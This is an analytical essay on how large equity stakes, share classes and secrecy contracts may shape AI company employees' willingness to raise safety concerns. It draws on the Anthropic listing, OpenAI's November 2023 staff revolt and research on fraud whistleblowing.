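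*Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2009) analysed about 270 prediction markets in which nearly 1,500 Google employees had traded. Traders overpriced outcomes that would be good for Google, and the bias was stronger on days when Google's stock was rising. The prizes did not depend on the share price, so traders who let a rise in the stock affect their forecasts were hurting their own chances of winning.

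This looks like wealth shaping belief, but new hires were more optimistic than longer-serving staff. If optimism simply followed wealth, the reverse should be true, because people who had joined before Google's 2004 listing would typically have made far more from its stock. New hires may have joined because they were enthusiasts, or may not yet have seen many projects run late. A rising share price could also put people in a good mood.

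The forecasts were still useful despite the bias. In *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2015), Cowgill and Zitzewitz compared markets at Google, Ford and a third company with forecasts by the companies' own experts. The markets' average squared error was up to 25 per cent lower. Experienced traders tended to bet against the optimism, and the errors shrank over time. Those traders found out whether they were right each time a contract closed, but an engineer who underestimates a one-in-a-thousand risk of disaster may work for decades without discovering the mistake.

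### Who joins and who stays

Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the community of people worried about AI. Fore adds that the company has tried to hire people motivated more by the work than by the money. These recruits may have been more worried about AI than most people, but to take the job they still had to think it was better for Anthropic to build powerful AI than to stay out.

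Those who stop believing this tend to leave. Suppose 20 of a company's 100 employees think it is reckless, and 10 of them quit. The share of doubters falls from 20 per cent to 11 per cent, even though nobody has changed their mind. Coxon's resignation had this effect on a tiny scale. A survey of the remaining staff would make the company look safer after each such departure.

Selection can also link large stakes to confidence, even if the stakes don't cause the confidence. Employees who think the stock is overpriced sell when they can, which leaves the larger stakes with those who believe in the company. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, would-be buyers were reportedly struggling to find Anthropic employees willing to sell, and many staff seemed to think the valuation was too low given the company's potential. An employee who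 kept all her shares would now have a larger stake than a colleague who sold, but she was optimistic before she had much of that wealth.

Some people try to guard against the bias when they join. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who moved from a charitable funder to Anthropic in late 2025, accepted equity. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he said he would arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see the stock lose value, but he recognised "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives". A reader asked why he would take equity at all, arguing that someone whose job might lead him to conclude that further training was unsafe should make sure he would not lose a fortune by saying so.

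Carlsmith's precaution deals well with fear of loss. It does less to prevent wishful reading, since the students in the lawsuit experiments stayed biased even after researchers warned them. A warning from someone with a large stake may, however, persuade more people, because giving it costs him money. That helps only if he still concludes that a warning is needed.

### What Anthropic's staff hold

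The $232 billion figure for Anthropic's staff equity may include the fortunes of the company's seven cofounders, which Fore puts at about $19.9 billion each. If it does, excluding them would leave about $93 billion and cut the average holding from $44 million to roughly $17.5 million.

Anthropic's employee equity pool almost certainly excludes nearly all of the founders' wealth, which is in ordinary shares. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) calculates the pool's value at the $83 offer price, using the 1.77 billion shares under employee stock options and 1.03 billion under RSUs listed in the final prospectus. Gerut (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*, reports that each founder's stake of 231 to 244 million shares included only about 2.8 million options and RSUs that were exercisable or about to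 vest. Even with their other recent grants, which vest later, the founders probably account for about $4 billion of the pool. Removing that would lower the average to about $43 million.

The average is also flawed because it excludes shares that staff already own outright and may include options belonging to people who have left. It does not subtract tax or the roughly $5 billion that employees would have to pay to exercise their options. The RSUs, worth $85 billion, had not vested by the day of the listing, so employees could lose an average of about $16 million each if dismissed.

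The typical employee holds much less than the mean. Cameron cites an estimate that 600 early employees hold more than $100 million each, but only about half of the staff hold more than $10 million, so the median is probably near $10 million.

Now suppose an employee's criticism cut Anthropic's value by 0.1 per cent.

| Holder | Stake at the offer price | Loss from a 0.1% fall |
|---|---|---|
| Employee near the median | about $10 million | $10,000 |
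| Employee with the mean holding | $44 million | $44,000 |
| Early hire | $100 million | $100,000 |
| Cofounder | about $19.9 billion | about $20 million |
| All staff options and RSUs | $232 billion | $232 million |

A person with $44 million in stock would hardly let a $44,000 loss decide whether she reports a dangerous model. She might think differently about a disclosure that delayed a major release and cut the share price by 10 per cent, which would cost her $4.4 million. But a disclosure would have to matter to investors to have that effect, and she might lose more by forfeiting her unvested stock.

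### Colleagues who own the same shares

The critic bears about one part in 5,300 of the loss she causes to Anthropic's staff. Her colleagues bear the other $232 million, though they have not chosen to speak and may think she is wrong. She at least gets to act on her conscience in return for her share of the loss.

Colleagues would not be able to detect a 0.1 per cent fall, though. It is about eight cents a share, and *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the stock fell more than 8 per cent on its second day of trading. Their resentment would probably depend more on how much attention the critic got, and on whether they thought she was being fair, than on how much money she had cost them.

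Resentment could still matter a great deal. Ruth's colleagues review her work, recommend her for projects and eat lunch with her. If she expects them to turn cold, she might keep a doubt to herself even though she doesn't fear her managers. OpenAI's petition of November 2023 is the best-known case of AI staff acting together while a share sale was pending, but it had too many other causes to show how strong this pressure is.

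Beliefs can also spread among colleagues without any pressure. A study of Google's prediction markets found that people who sat within a few feet of each other made similar trades. An engineer may pick up either optimism or alarm from the people who sit near her.

The largest body of evidence on how shared ownership affects relations at work comes from ordinary companies. For *Shared Capitalism at Work* (2010), Kruse, Freeman and Blasi surveyed more than 40,000 employees at 14 companies that paid staff partly through stock, options or profit-sharing. Employees with more of this pay generally reported more loyalty and less intention to look for another job. The results were best where companies also trained staff, gave them a say in decisions and did not supervise them closely.

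The survey asked employees what they would do if a colleague was not working as hard or as well as he should. Those with a larger share in the company's results were more likely to speak to the colleague or a supervisor, and less likely to do nothing. This fits Hirschman's idea that loyalty encourages people to complain and fix things, and it is evidence against the assumption that equity always discourages dissent.

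But a lazy colleague costs the owners money. An engineer with equity may be quicker than one without it to report somebody who botches a safety test, because a bad launch could hurt the company. We can't infer from the survey question whether she would challenge a launch she thinks is dangerous for the public but profitable for her. Studies of fraud reporting come closer to that case. The survey also relied on what people said they would do, and enthusiastic employees may have chosen companies that offered ownership.

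### Equity promised to charity

According to Canelakes, about half of Anthropic's staff take part in a programme for donating equity, and the company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving staff and one for each pledged by newer staff. She cites an estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion, which the company would match with roughly $53 billion in stock at $95 a share.

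Giving stock away weakens an employee's selfish reason for keeping quiet, but it doesn't always reduce the amount of money she cares about that depends on the share price. Suppose Ruth has $10 million in stock at a company that matches donations 3-for-1, and she pledges $2 million of it. She keeps $8 million, and charities are due $8 million in stock, including the match. A 1 per cent fall in the share price now costs her $80,000 and the charities another $80,000. If she cares about their money as much as her own, the loss that matters to her is $160,000, up from $100,000 before the pledge.

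She may also find it easier to justify keeping quiet about a failed test if she is protecting money for malaria nets or AI safety research rather than for a house. Few people like to think that they stayed silent for their own gain.

The charity can end this dependence by selling the shares and investing elsewhere, but that will take time. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their stock until spring 2027. Donor-advised funds may then add another delay, because they don't have to pay out a minimum amount to working charities each year.

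The cofounders have pledged 80 per cent of their equity, which Anthropic's filing describes as a voluntary and revocable promise. A founder who fulfilled the pledge would still have about $4 billion at the offer price. Sataua (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that a founder could give away 98 per cent of their shares and still keep a say over the special share that carries 50.1 per cent of the general shareholder vote.

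The groups that receive the money may have the same conflict. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, gives the example of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both list. Stan concludes that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations.

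That describes future funding better than present funding. A grant that Redwood has already received doesn't shrink when a share price falls, and Coefficient's founding donors, Cari Tuna and the Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz, were rich before AI companies were worth much. Pollard reports that the couple moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit to avoid profiting from it personally, though the nonprofit will still have more to give away if Anthropic does well.

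A safety group hoping for donations from Anthropic's staff has a reason to go easy on Anthropic that it doesn't have with OpenAI. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the effective altruism movement, which encourages people to give where it does the most good, has grown too close to AI companies. Yet several prominent people in AI safety publicly broke with Anthropic in the months before its listing, when the donations were about to arrive. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". The prospect of money has therefore not silenced the field, though the groups with the most hope of a grant may not be the ones talking to reporters.

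### Equity as a share in the mission

Companies usually defend staff equity as a way to make employees care about the whole company. An AI company with a safety mission can add that a disaster would destroy its share price, so owners have a strong reason to prevent one. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company wants to show "that it's possible to build AI carefully and succeed commercially". If that is right, an employee who wants the stock to rise should also want thorough testing. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei making a related claim at the listing, that a stronger financial position "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing".

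Equity gives employees a reason to avoid accidents that would hurt the company. A careless release can drive away customers, and a company with plenty of cash can afford to delay a product. But shareholders can lose no more than their shares, however much harm the company does to everyone else. Suppose a launch has a 99 per cent chance of raising the stock by 10 per cent and a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster that makes it worthless. For an employee with $10 million of stock, the launch would add an average of $890,000 to its value. That figure is the same whether the disaster kills nobody or a million people. Any reason to weigh the harm to other people has to come from the employee's conscience or the law.

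The Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita told NPR that employees' financial stakes could influence decisions about safety, because investors will react when a cautious choice hurts profits. Anthropic has accepted part of this argument in its own structure. Its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trust that elects most of its board as made up of "financially disinterested trustees". Those trustees have no shares to protect, but much of what they know about an unreleased model presumably has to come from people who do.

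## Staff acting as a bloc: the November 2023 revolt and employee votes

Employees who own many shares can oppose directors who own none. This happened at OpenAI in November 2023, when the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman and nearly all the staff threatened to leave too.

### Five days at OpenAI

On Friday 17 November the board announced that it had removed Altman because he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Three of the four directors behind the decision, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, were outsiders without equity. The fourth, Ilya Sutskever, was OpenAI's chief scientist. The directors gave no examples of what Altman had done. The next day Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff that the decision resulted from a breakdown in communication, not from malfeasance or the company's safety practices.

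Talks to bring Altman back failed on Sunday, and the board hired Emmett Shear, a cofounder of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Within hours, Microsoft said it would hire Altman and Greg Brockman, who had quit as OpenAI's president in protest, to run a new research group.

On Monday staff circulated a letter that more than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed. The signers wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft unless all the directors resigned and Altman and Brockman were reinstated. Microsoft had assured them that it would have jobs for everyone. Sutskever also signed, and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

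OpenAI announced Altman's return late on Tuesday, after what Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026) calls an "unprecedented employee revolt and huge pressure from investors". Only one of the four directors who had removed him, D'Angelo, kept his seat.

### The money at stake

The share sale that the dismissal put in doubt would reportedly have valued OpenAI at $86 billion, about three times its valuation in a sale early that year. Sacra's *Fundraising Fuels OpenAI Employee Upside* supposes that an engineer with two years at the company might have had about $8 million of units to sell, but it doesn't explain the figure.

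Many of the people who signed had no equity they could sell. OpenAI had about 375 employees in January 2023, so even if all of them stayed and signed, more than 320 signatories must have joined since. On the standard schedule, nothing vests until an employee's first anniversary, so these newer employees cannot have signed in order to cash out in the pending sale. They did have large unvested grants in a company that might be about to collapse. For example, a grant of $2 million in PPUs from early 2023 would have been worth about $6.4 million by November if the units rose in step with the company's valuation.

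Microsoft's chief technology officer promised OpenAI's staff jobs that matched their pay, but he did not say what would happen to the OpenAI equity units they already owned if they left. A long-serving engineer would do best financially if the staff letter's threat to quit worked and she never had to leave. Business Insider reported in December 2023 that many employees had not wanted to work for Microsoft, and that the letter's organisers were long-serving staff with a lot of equity.

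### Other reasons to sign

Many employees liked Altman, and some had worked with him for years. Sacra argues that their pay depended on his ability to keep raising money at higher valuations. If so, even the employees themselves would find it hard to separate loyalty from self-interest, since they could sincerely admire Altman and also profit from his leadership.

The board also gave staff very little reason to take its side. The employees' letter complained that the directors had never given written evidence for their allegations. Some evidence existed. In an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever testified that he had written the outside directors a memo of about 52 pages on Altman's conduct. He also said he had not expected employees to feel strongly about the dismissal either way. If the board had shown staff a version of the memo, some might have refused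 to sign the letter, and outsiders would know more about how much the secrecy mattered.

Employees also had good reason to fear that OpenAI would fall apart. According to their letter, the board had told executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission", and Sutskever testified that Toner had said something to that effect. I think fear of collapse best explains Sutskever's change of mind. The pending sale had not stopped him from voting to dismiss Altman on Friday, but by Monday the company's survival was in question.

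In a podcast interview in May 2024, Toner said that people inside OpenAI had been led to believe the company would cease to exist unless Altman returned with a new board. She thought some fell in line because they were about to make a lot of money, and others because they loved their team or their work. She also said outsiders had underestimated "how scared people are to go against Sam". Toner had lost her board seat, so she had a reason to prefer explanations in which staff did not freely reject her judgement, but she described money as only one of several motives.

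Employees told Business Insider that they had felt pressure to sign the letter, with colleagues phoning late on Sunday night. One OpenAI employee replied on social media that half the company had signed between two and three in the morning, which he thought was too fast for peer pressure. I'm not sure the speed is evidence against pressure. An employee who watches hundreds of names appear in an hour may feel more of it than one who gets a polite request and a week to decide.

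Money probably helped make the letter nearly unanimous, but fear of OpenAI collapsing would alone be enough to explain most of the signatures. The two motives are hard to separate, because a collapse would have ended the jobs and the research as well as destroying the equity.

### What could separate the explanations

Signing rates by size of holding would help show whether equity influenced who signed. If 97 per cent of the half of staff with larger holdings signed and 85 per cent of the other half did, the gap would be far too large to be due to chance. But staff with larger holdings had mostly been there longer, so they also knew Altman better and had more friends among the signatories. A fairer comparison would be between people who joined in the same months but had grants of different sizes.

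The order in which employees signed could be better evidence of why they signed than the totals. If they were responding to pressure, those with little equity would be expected to sign late, once most of their team had, whereas shared anger at the board would lead large and small holders alike to sign early. A third comparison is between employees whose units qualified for the pending share sale and those who narrowly missed the cut-off. Both groups would have lost their jobs if the company collapsed, but only the first was about to be paid.

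OpenAI has records of how much equity each employee held, and the letter was signed by name. Outsiders cannot match signatories to their equity because individual holdings are private.

### How a board can keep its powers and still lose

OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but they could not make anyone work for his replacement. Without its researchers, the company would have been worth little to Microsoft and could have done little for its mission.

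A single employee who threatens to resign has little leverage and a lot to lose. Suppose she has $6 million in units and a rival offers her $3 million in stock. If she leaves alone, she gives up about $3 million, because her units would have kept nearly all their value. If 700 colleagues are leaving too, the units she would keep by staying might be worth only $600,000, so leaving makes her $2.4 million better off. She is also less likely to be punished, since a board can hardly dismiss nine-tenths of the staff. Each signature therefore gives the next employee less to lose by signing.

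In this way, equity that discourages a lone critic can encourage staff to protest together, provided they want something that will raise the share price. Staff who threatened to quit over a dangerous launch would have a harder time, because their demand would lower the value of their own equity and a rival might be slow to hire hundreds of people who had just blocked a launch.

OpenAI barred directors with a financial stake from voting on conflicts between money and mission, but the rule did not apply to employees with equity, who could defeat the board's vote.

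The revolt was not clearly a defeat for safety, though. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review blamed the dismissal on a breakdown in trust rather than on safety concerns. Toner has said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, which would make the two harder to separate. Still, nobody had told staff of a specific danger, so they were not weighing one against their shares.

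A power narrower than firing the chief executive might provoke less resistance from staff. Under a 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Staff have less reason to revolt over one late product, and the committee would not need to find a new chief executive over a weekend. A halt that lasted a year might provoke more resistance.

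### Anthropic's employee shares

Anthropic has also given its staff a formal vote. When it filed for its listing in October 2026, it described a new Class E stock for employees other than the cofounders. The table compares this stock with the company's other classes.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, cofounders and other ordinary stockholders | General matters, with 49.9% of the vote between them | Yes |
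| E | Employees other than the cofounders | "Certain limited matters" | None |
| F | A company owned by seven cofounders (one share) | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | None |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | The election of most of the board | None |

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the general vote elects three of the seven directors and the Trust elects four. The trustees choose their own successors.

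Seven cofounders share control of Class F. Any four of them can decide how it votes, as Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. If no majority agrees, its votes divide in the same proportions as those of Class A. The share lapses once fewer than three of the seven have remained for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

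The important part of Class E for staff is the "limited matters", which the cover of the filing leaves to a later section. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes them as "specified protections" without listing them. That phrase suggests a right to block certain changes, which would be much weaker than a right to make them.

### Could founders and staff overrule the Trust?

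One of the main conclusions of *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) is that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. Mowshowitz read the filing closely, so his conclusion deserves some weight, but whether it is right depends on the method they would use.

They could not do it by electing directors. Even if every employee voted their ordinary shares with the founders, they would fill only the three seats the founders can already fill alone. Zinner mentions an additional approval requirement for one of the Trust's four seats. If founders or staff held that approval, they could block one appointment, but the Trust would still choose the other three directors, and no rival candidate could take the fourth seat unless the Trust chose them.

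Amending the company's charter looks difficult too. Delaware law normally requires the board to propose an amendment before stockholders vote on it, and the Trust elects most of the board. Delaware law also gives the holders of a class of stock a separate vote on changes that would harm that class's special rights, and the Trust is the only holder of Class T. The charter in force before the listing had a similar safeguard. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a forum post, found that converting the Trust's share into ordinary stock required the Trust's consent, and that no clause in that charter let other stockholders override the Trust.

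The more promising route is the Trust's founding agreement, which was still unpublished when loops wrote. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by people who worked on the Trust's design, mentions a required supermajority of stockholders that grows over time. Fortune (2026) reported in June on a paper arguing that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the Trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* had earlier objected that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the Trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

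Mowshowitz would be right if the listing replaced that supermajority with a joint vote of the founders and Class E. I think he most likely meant this, but that is a guess. Such a change would also give Anthropic a reason to create Class E. If the old rule had required 85 per cent of the general vote, the founders, with 50.1 per cent, would also have needed about 70 per cent of the Class A votes, including any they held themselves. A separate staff vote could let them act without outside investors' support.

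It could equally have been meant to restrain them. Class E is an extra check if a change to the Trust requires the trustees, the founders and the staff all to agree, but it is a way to bypass the Trust if the founders and staff can act without the trustees. The words "specified protections" would fit both arrangements, which have nearly opposite effects on safety.

### Safety or staff wealth

Class E has no economic rights, but its holders' options and RSUs were worth $232 billion at the offer price. If directors chosen by the Trust delayed a powerful model and the stock fell by 10 per cent, staff awards would lose roughly $23 billion in value. The trustees would lose nothing because they own no shares.

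If staff could then vote to weaken the Trust, they could do so because they sincerely believed that the delay had let a less careful company take the lead. Many of them might be right to worry about that, but their shares would also give them a financial reason to believe it.

A staff vote could protect safety in the opposite case, where the trustees or founders threaten it. The trustees might appoint directors who want to ship faster, or the founders might try to drop the company's public-benefit purpose. Employees know more than any trustee about what the models do in testing, and a right to block such changes would let them act on that knowledge.

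None of these votes directly decides whether to release a model. Popular AI notes that the filing denies the Trust any authority over daily management or strategy. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing in the prospectus explicitly requiring such decisions to be referred to the board. In a serious dispute, the Trust's directors would probably have to replace the chief executive, as OpenAI's directors did, and staff could threaten to leave regardless of what their Class E shares allowed.

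The threat would be harder to make credible at Anthropic than it was at OpenAI. Anthropic's unvested RSUs alone were worth $85 billion at the offer price, about as much as all of OpenAI in November 2023, and few employers could replace that equity for the whole staff. A rival could still hire the two hundred researchers it most wanted. Investors and every employee deciding whether to sign would also see the share price fall within minutes.

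One advantage of a ballot over an open letter is that it can be secret. OpenAI's staff could see which of their colleagues had signed the letter, so anyone who didn't sign risked being noticed. If Anthropic counted Class E votes confidentially, an engineer could side with the Trust without her manager or colleagues finding out.

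## What other industries show about stock, secrecy contracts and whistleblowing

Too few people at AI companies have publicly criticised their employers for anyone to measure how equity affects the decision to speak out. Accounting fraud offers more cases. Since the 1990s, shareholders have sued hundreds of large American companies for misstating their results, and news reports often identify who exposed the problem.

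### Stock options at companies that misreported

Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, came closest to testing whether equity, in their case stock options, keeps employees silent. Misreporting usually props up the share price, so an employee who exposes it may send the price below what her options require her to pay for shares, making them worthless.

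They identified 663 companies that shareholders had sued over alleged misreporting between 1996 and 2011, in 784 cases. They compared these with companies that faced no such allegation, and compared each company's grants while it was misreporting with its own grants in other years. Posner (2016) gives the average grants to rank-and-file staff:

| Companies | Options granted, as a share of all the company's stock |
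|---|---|
| No alleged misreporting | 1.62% |
| Misreporting, before it began | 2.17% |
| Misreporting, while it lasted | 2.49% |
| Misreporting, afterwards | 1.67% |
| While it lasted, an employee blew the whistle | 1.37% |
| While it lasted, no employee did | 2.44% |

(The last two rows must come from a somewhat different set of cases, since both are below the overall figure of 2.49 per cent.)

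Companies where nobody blew the whistle had granted 78 per cent more options than companies where somebody did. Staff at the companies without a whistleblower also held more options in total, covering 6.14 per cent of the company's stock compared with 3.47 per cent at the others.

This is mainly evidence about the fourth way equity can lead to silence, a shared interest in the company's value. Fear of losing unvested options could also have contributed, but the researchers had no data on vesting. They also counted whistleblowing only at companies that were eventually caught. In their data, an employee who complained to her manager without result would look the same as one who said nothing.

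Grants rose when the misreporting began and fell when it stopped, which weakens one rival explanation, that generous companies simply happen to be prone to fraud. But the rise was small. Misreporting companies were already granting 0.55 percentage points more than the others beforehand, nearly two-thirds of the gap during the misreporting. Morris (2017), in *Researchers Find Companies Issue More Stock Options When They’re Committing Fraud*, says misreporting companies granted 14 per cent more than innocent ones. The raw averages imply 54 per cent, and 14 per cent is close to the misreporting companies' increase over their own earlier grants.

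Another factor, such as pressure to grow, could also have raised both grants and fraud. A company under that pressure might recruit aggressively, give options to new staff and exaggerate its sales without trying to silence anyone. Once the fraud came out, it would hire fewer people and so grant fewer options.

The comparison between companies with and without a whistleblower matters more for employee silence, but it rests on less data. Morris reports that only about 10 per cent of the companies, fewer than 70, had one. Outsiders may also watch some companies more closely than others. Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western found in *Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management* (2019) that companies that increased staff option pay manipulated their reported earnings more, though the effect was weaker under intense monitoring. They suggested in *How Rank and File Equity Compensation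 Affects Earnings Management* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019) that monitors should focus more on financial reporting where staff receive large grants. If some monitors already do this, an outsider might expose a fraud at such a company before any employee decided to speak, and the employees would seem to have kept quiet because of their options.

In a published discussion of the options study by Call and colleagues, Sloan (2016) called its evidence "largely circumstantial and puzzling in several respects". Call and colleagues also used the word "circumstantial", because they could not observe why anyone spoke or stayed silent. Rajgopal went further in publicity for the study, claiming in Athens CEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few* (2016) that even a small increase in stock-based pay can make an employee less likely to report wrongdoing.

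The study could also understate the effect, because its sample excludes any company where options kept every employee quiet and no outsider noticed the fraud. Nobody appears to have published a replication with newer cases.

### Experiments with vesting

Experiments can vary the vesting schedule while keeping everything else the same. Scheetz, Wall and Wilson, in *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, gave 211 people who had received options a story about a manager who discovers that her boss is inflating profits. Options make up about 80 per cent of the manager's yearly pay. The first quarter of the options would vest either the next day or in four years, depending on the version of the story. The researchers also varied whether the options were currently worth exercising. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to report the boss through an anonymous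 hotline.

People with valuable options about to vest were the most willing to report, averaging 6.04. We would expect the opposite if people mainly feared losing their options. The next highest average, 5.80, came from people whose options were far from vesting and currently worthless.

The researchers asked people with options about to vest whether they would sell if they discovered the fraud, and 65 per cent said they would. Most of those asked knew that this would be insider trading. Those who planned to sell were no more willing to report the fraud than the rest, even though selling first would remove much of what they stood to lose by reporting it.

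A comparison group who read the story without options had an average willingness of 5.85, against 5.69 for the option holders. The difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers took this as support for Sloan's doubts. The support is weak because the margin of error allows for options lowering willingness by as much as 0.45 points, and 57 per cent of the comparison group had held options at some time. The anonymous hotline also removed much of the fear of dismissal, so the experiment hardly tested the third route, the loss of unvested equity. And it measured what people said they would do, when they would probably be less brave at work.

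Two other experiments suggest that having to wait to sell stock can make people more willing to report fraud. In *The Effects of Compensation Structures and Monetary Rewards on Managers' Decisions*, Rose, Brink and Norman (2018) found that managers with unrestricted stock were less willing to blow the whistle than managers with restricted stock, which they could not yet sell. Managers with unrestricted stock could sell before the news came out, which gave them a reason to delay it.

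*Restricted Stock is on the Rise* (2022) found that longer vesting went with more whistleblowing at public companies but less at private ones. If that holds for AI, the same four-year schedule could encourage reporting at Anthropic, which is now public, and discourage it at OpenAI, which is still private. But one experiment about fraud is weak evidence for this. Fraud tends to grow until someone finds it, so an employee who must hold stock for four years has good reason to stop it early. An engineer who thinks a launch has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster has less financial reason to speak up, because her stock will most likely vest without one.

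### What happened to employees who exposed fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, examined 216 alleged frauds at American companies with more than $750 million in assets. They read roughly 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed it. Of the cases that a company's own management or board did not uncover, employees exposed 17 per cent, more than any other group. Shareholders exposed only 3 per cent, although they had money at risk. Employees often came across the evidence in their work, while a shareholder would have had to look for it.

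The sample contained 27 employee whistleblowers, of whom 37 per cent hid their identity. Of the other 17, about 14 (82 per cent) said that their employer had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. Many said they had to move to another industry, and often another town.

These figures on the consequences of speaking are relevant to the third route, but the researchers did not measure how much unvested equity anyone lost. If Ruth, with $6 million in unvested shares, used 82 per cent as her chance of dismissal, her expected loss would be $4.9 million. That would be too pessimistic for most complaints. Some of the 14 kept their jobs in a different role, and all of them had exposed a scandal large enough to reach the newspapers and the courts, so the figures leave out problems that a manager quietly fixed.

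The figures could also understate how much a typical employee would suffer for speaking up. People who expected to suffer most would have been the most likely to keep quiet, so the sample presumably contains those who thought they could bear the consequences.

The researchers also looked at share prices, which bear on the fourth route. On average, a company's stock fell by 20 per cent in the two days around the exposure. In Ruth's earlier sums, her criticism lowered the price by 1 per cent and cost her $100,000. A 20 per cent fall would cost her $2 million of her $10 million in vested and unvested shares. But most criticism of an AI company's safety work does not reveal that the company's profits were false, so investors would have less reason to sell.

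They also tested the more hopeful idea that equity makes employees more likely to expose fraud. They reclassified employees as monitors with a financial interest if the average worker at their company held more than $6,699 in options. People with money at risk were still not significantly more likely to expose a fraud. The test wasn't designed to detect whether options kept employees quiet, and the sums were far too small for us to learn much about AI companies from the result.

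### Paying people to speak

American law offers some whistleblowers a financial reason to speak. Under the False Claims Act, a person who reveals fraud against the federal government can receive 15 to 30 per cent of the money it recovers. The law covers much health-care fraud because the government pays so many of the bills. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41 per cent of health-care frauds and 14 per cent of frauds in other industries.

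The study also tested other explanations for the gap. Staff in regulated industries generally were no more likely to expose fraud, and the difference remained after adjusting for how many layers of management companies had. Rewards did not seem to attract baseless accusations either, since a smaller share of lawsuits in health care were frivolous. Three of the whistleblowers in the sample had already collected awards of $35 million, $35 million and $70 million, after waiting five to ten years.

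The health-care result also complicates the options study. Technology companies traditionally gave staff many options, and few of these companies relied on government health spending. Some of the silence at companies that granted many options could therefore reflect a lack of rewards for whistleblowing, and the raw averages do not separate this from the effect of the options.

The effect of legal protection is less clear. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 strengthened protection for employees who report fraud at listed companies. Dyck and colleagues found that the employees' share of exposed frauds then fell from 18 to 13 per cent, and took this as a sign that the protection had not encouraged people to report. But auditors' share rose from 6 to 24 per cent over the same period, so the employees' share could have fallen even if just as many of them were speaking up.

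James Wainberg, Leslie Berger and Stephen Perreault found in an experiment that financial awards meant to encourage whistleblowing can instead delay reports. Wainberg explains in *Study says financial awards can actually discourage whistleblowers from reporting fraud* (2017) that mentioning an award makes people weigh costs and benefits instead of asking what is right. An employee who expects too small an award might then keep quiet about fraud she would have reported if nobody had mentioned money.

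At a 2017 conference covered by ProMarket, Andrew Call said that only 0.2 per cent of tips under the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower reward programme had led to an award. ProMarket also cites a study of about 42,000 federal employees in which moral concerns influenced reporting more than personal benefit did. Stephen Kohn, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, replied that nobody earning hundreds of thousands of dollars will report corruption if it means going "to the poorhouse". The two views are compatible, since someone may want to report for moral reasons but keep quiet because they cannot afford to lose their income.

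These studies show that financial incentives can affect whether people report wrongdoing, which makes it more plausible that the threat of losing equity could silence some of them. None of the studies directly tests whether equity has this effect.

### What workers wrote when secrecy laws changed

Laws that narrow secrecy contracts let researchers measure how speech changes. In *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2022) studied laws in California and New Jersey (2019) and Illinois (2020) that stopped employers from using NDAs to hide certain unlawful conduct at work. They count non-disparagement clauses as NDAs because employers often combine the two.

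The researchers analysed about 3.7 million reviews on Glassdoor, a website where people anonymously rate their employers. They compared reviews before and after each law, in states with and without one, and in industries where NDAs were more and less common. The industry comparison helps separate the effect of the NDA laws from that of other measures against harassment, which the same states passed at about the same time. Those measures should have affected all workers, while an NDA law should mainly affect people bound by NDAs.

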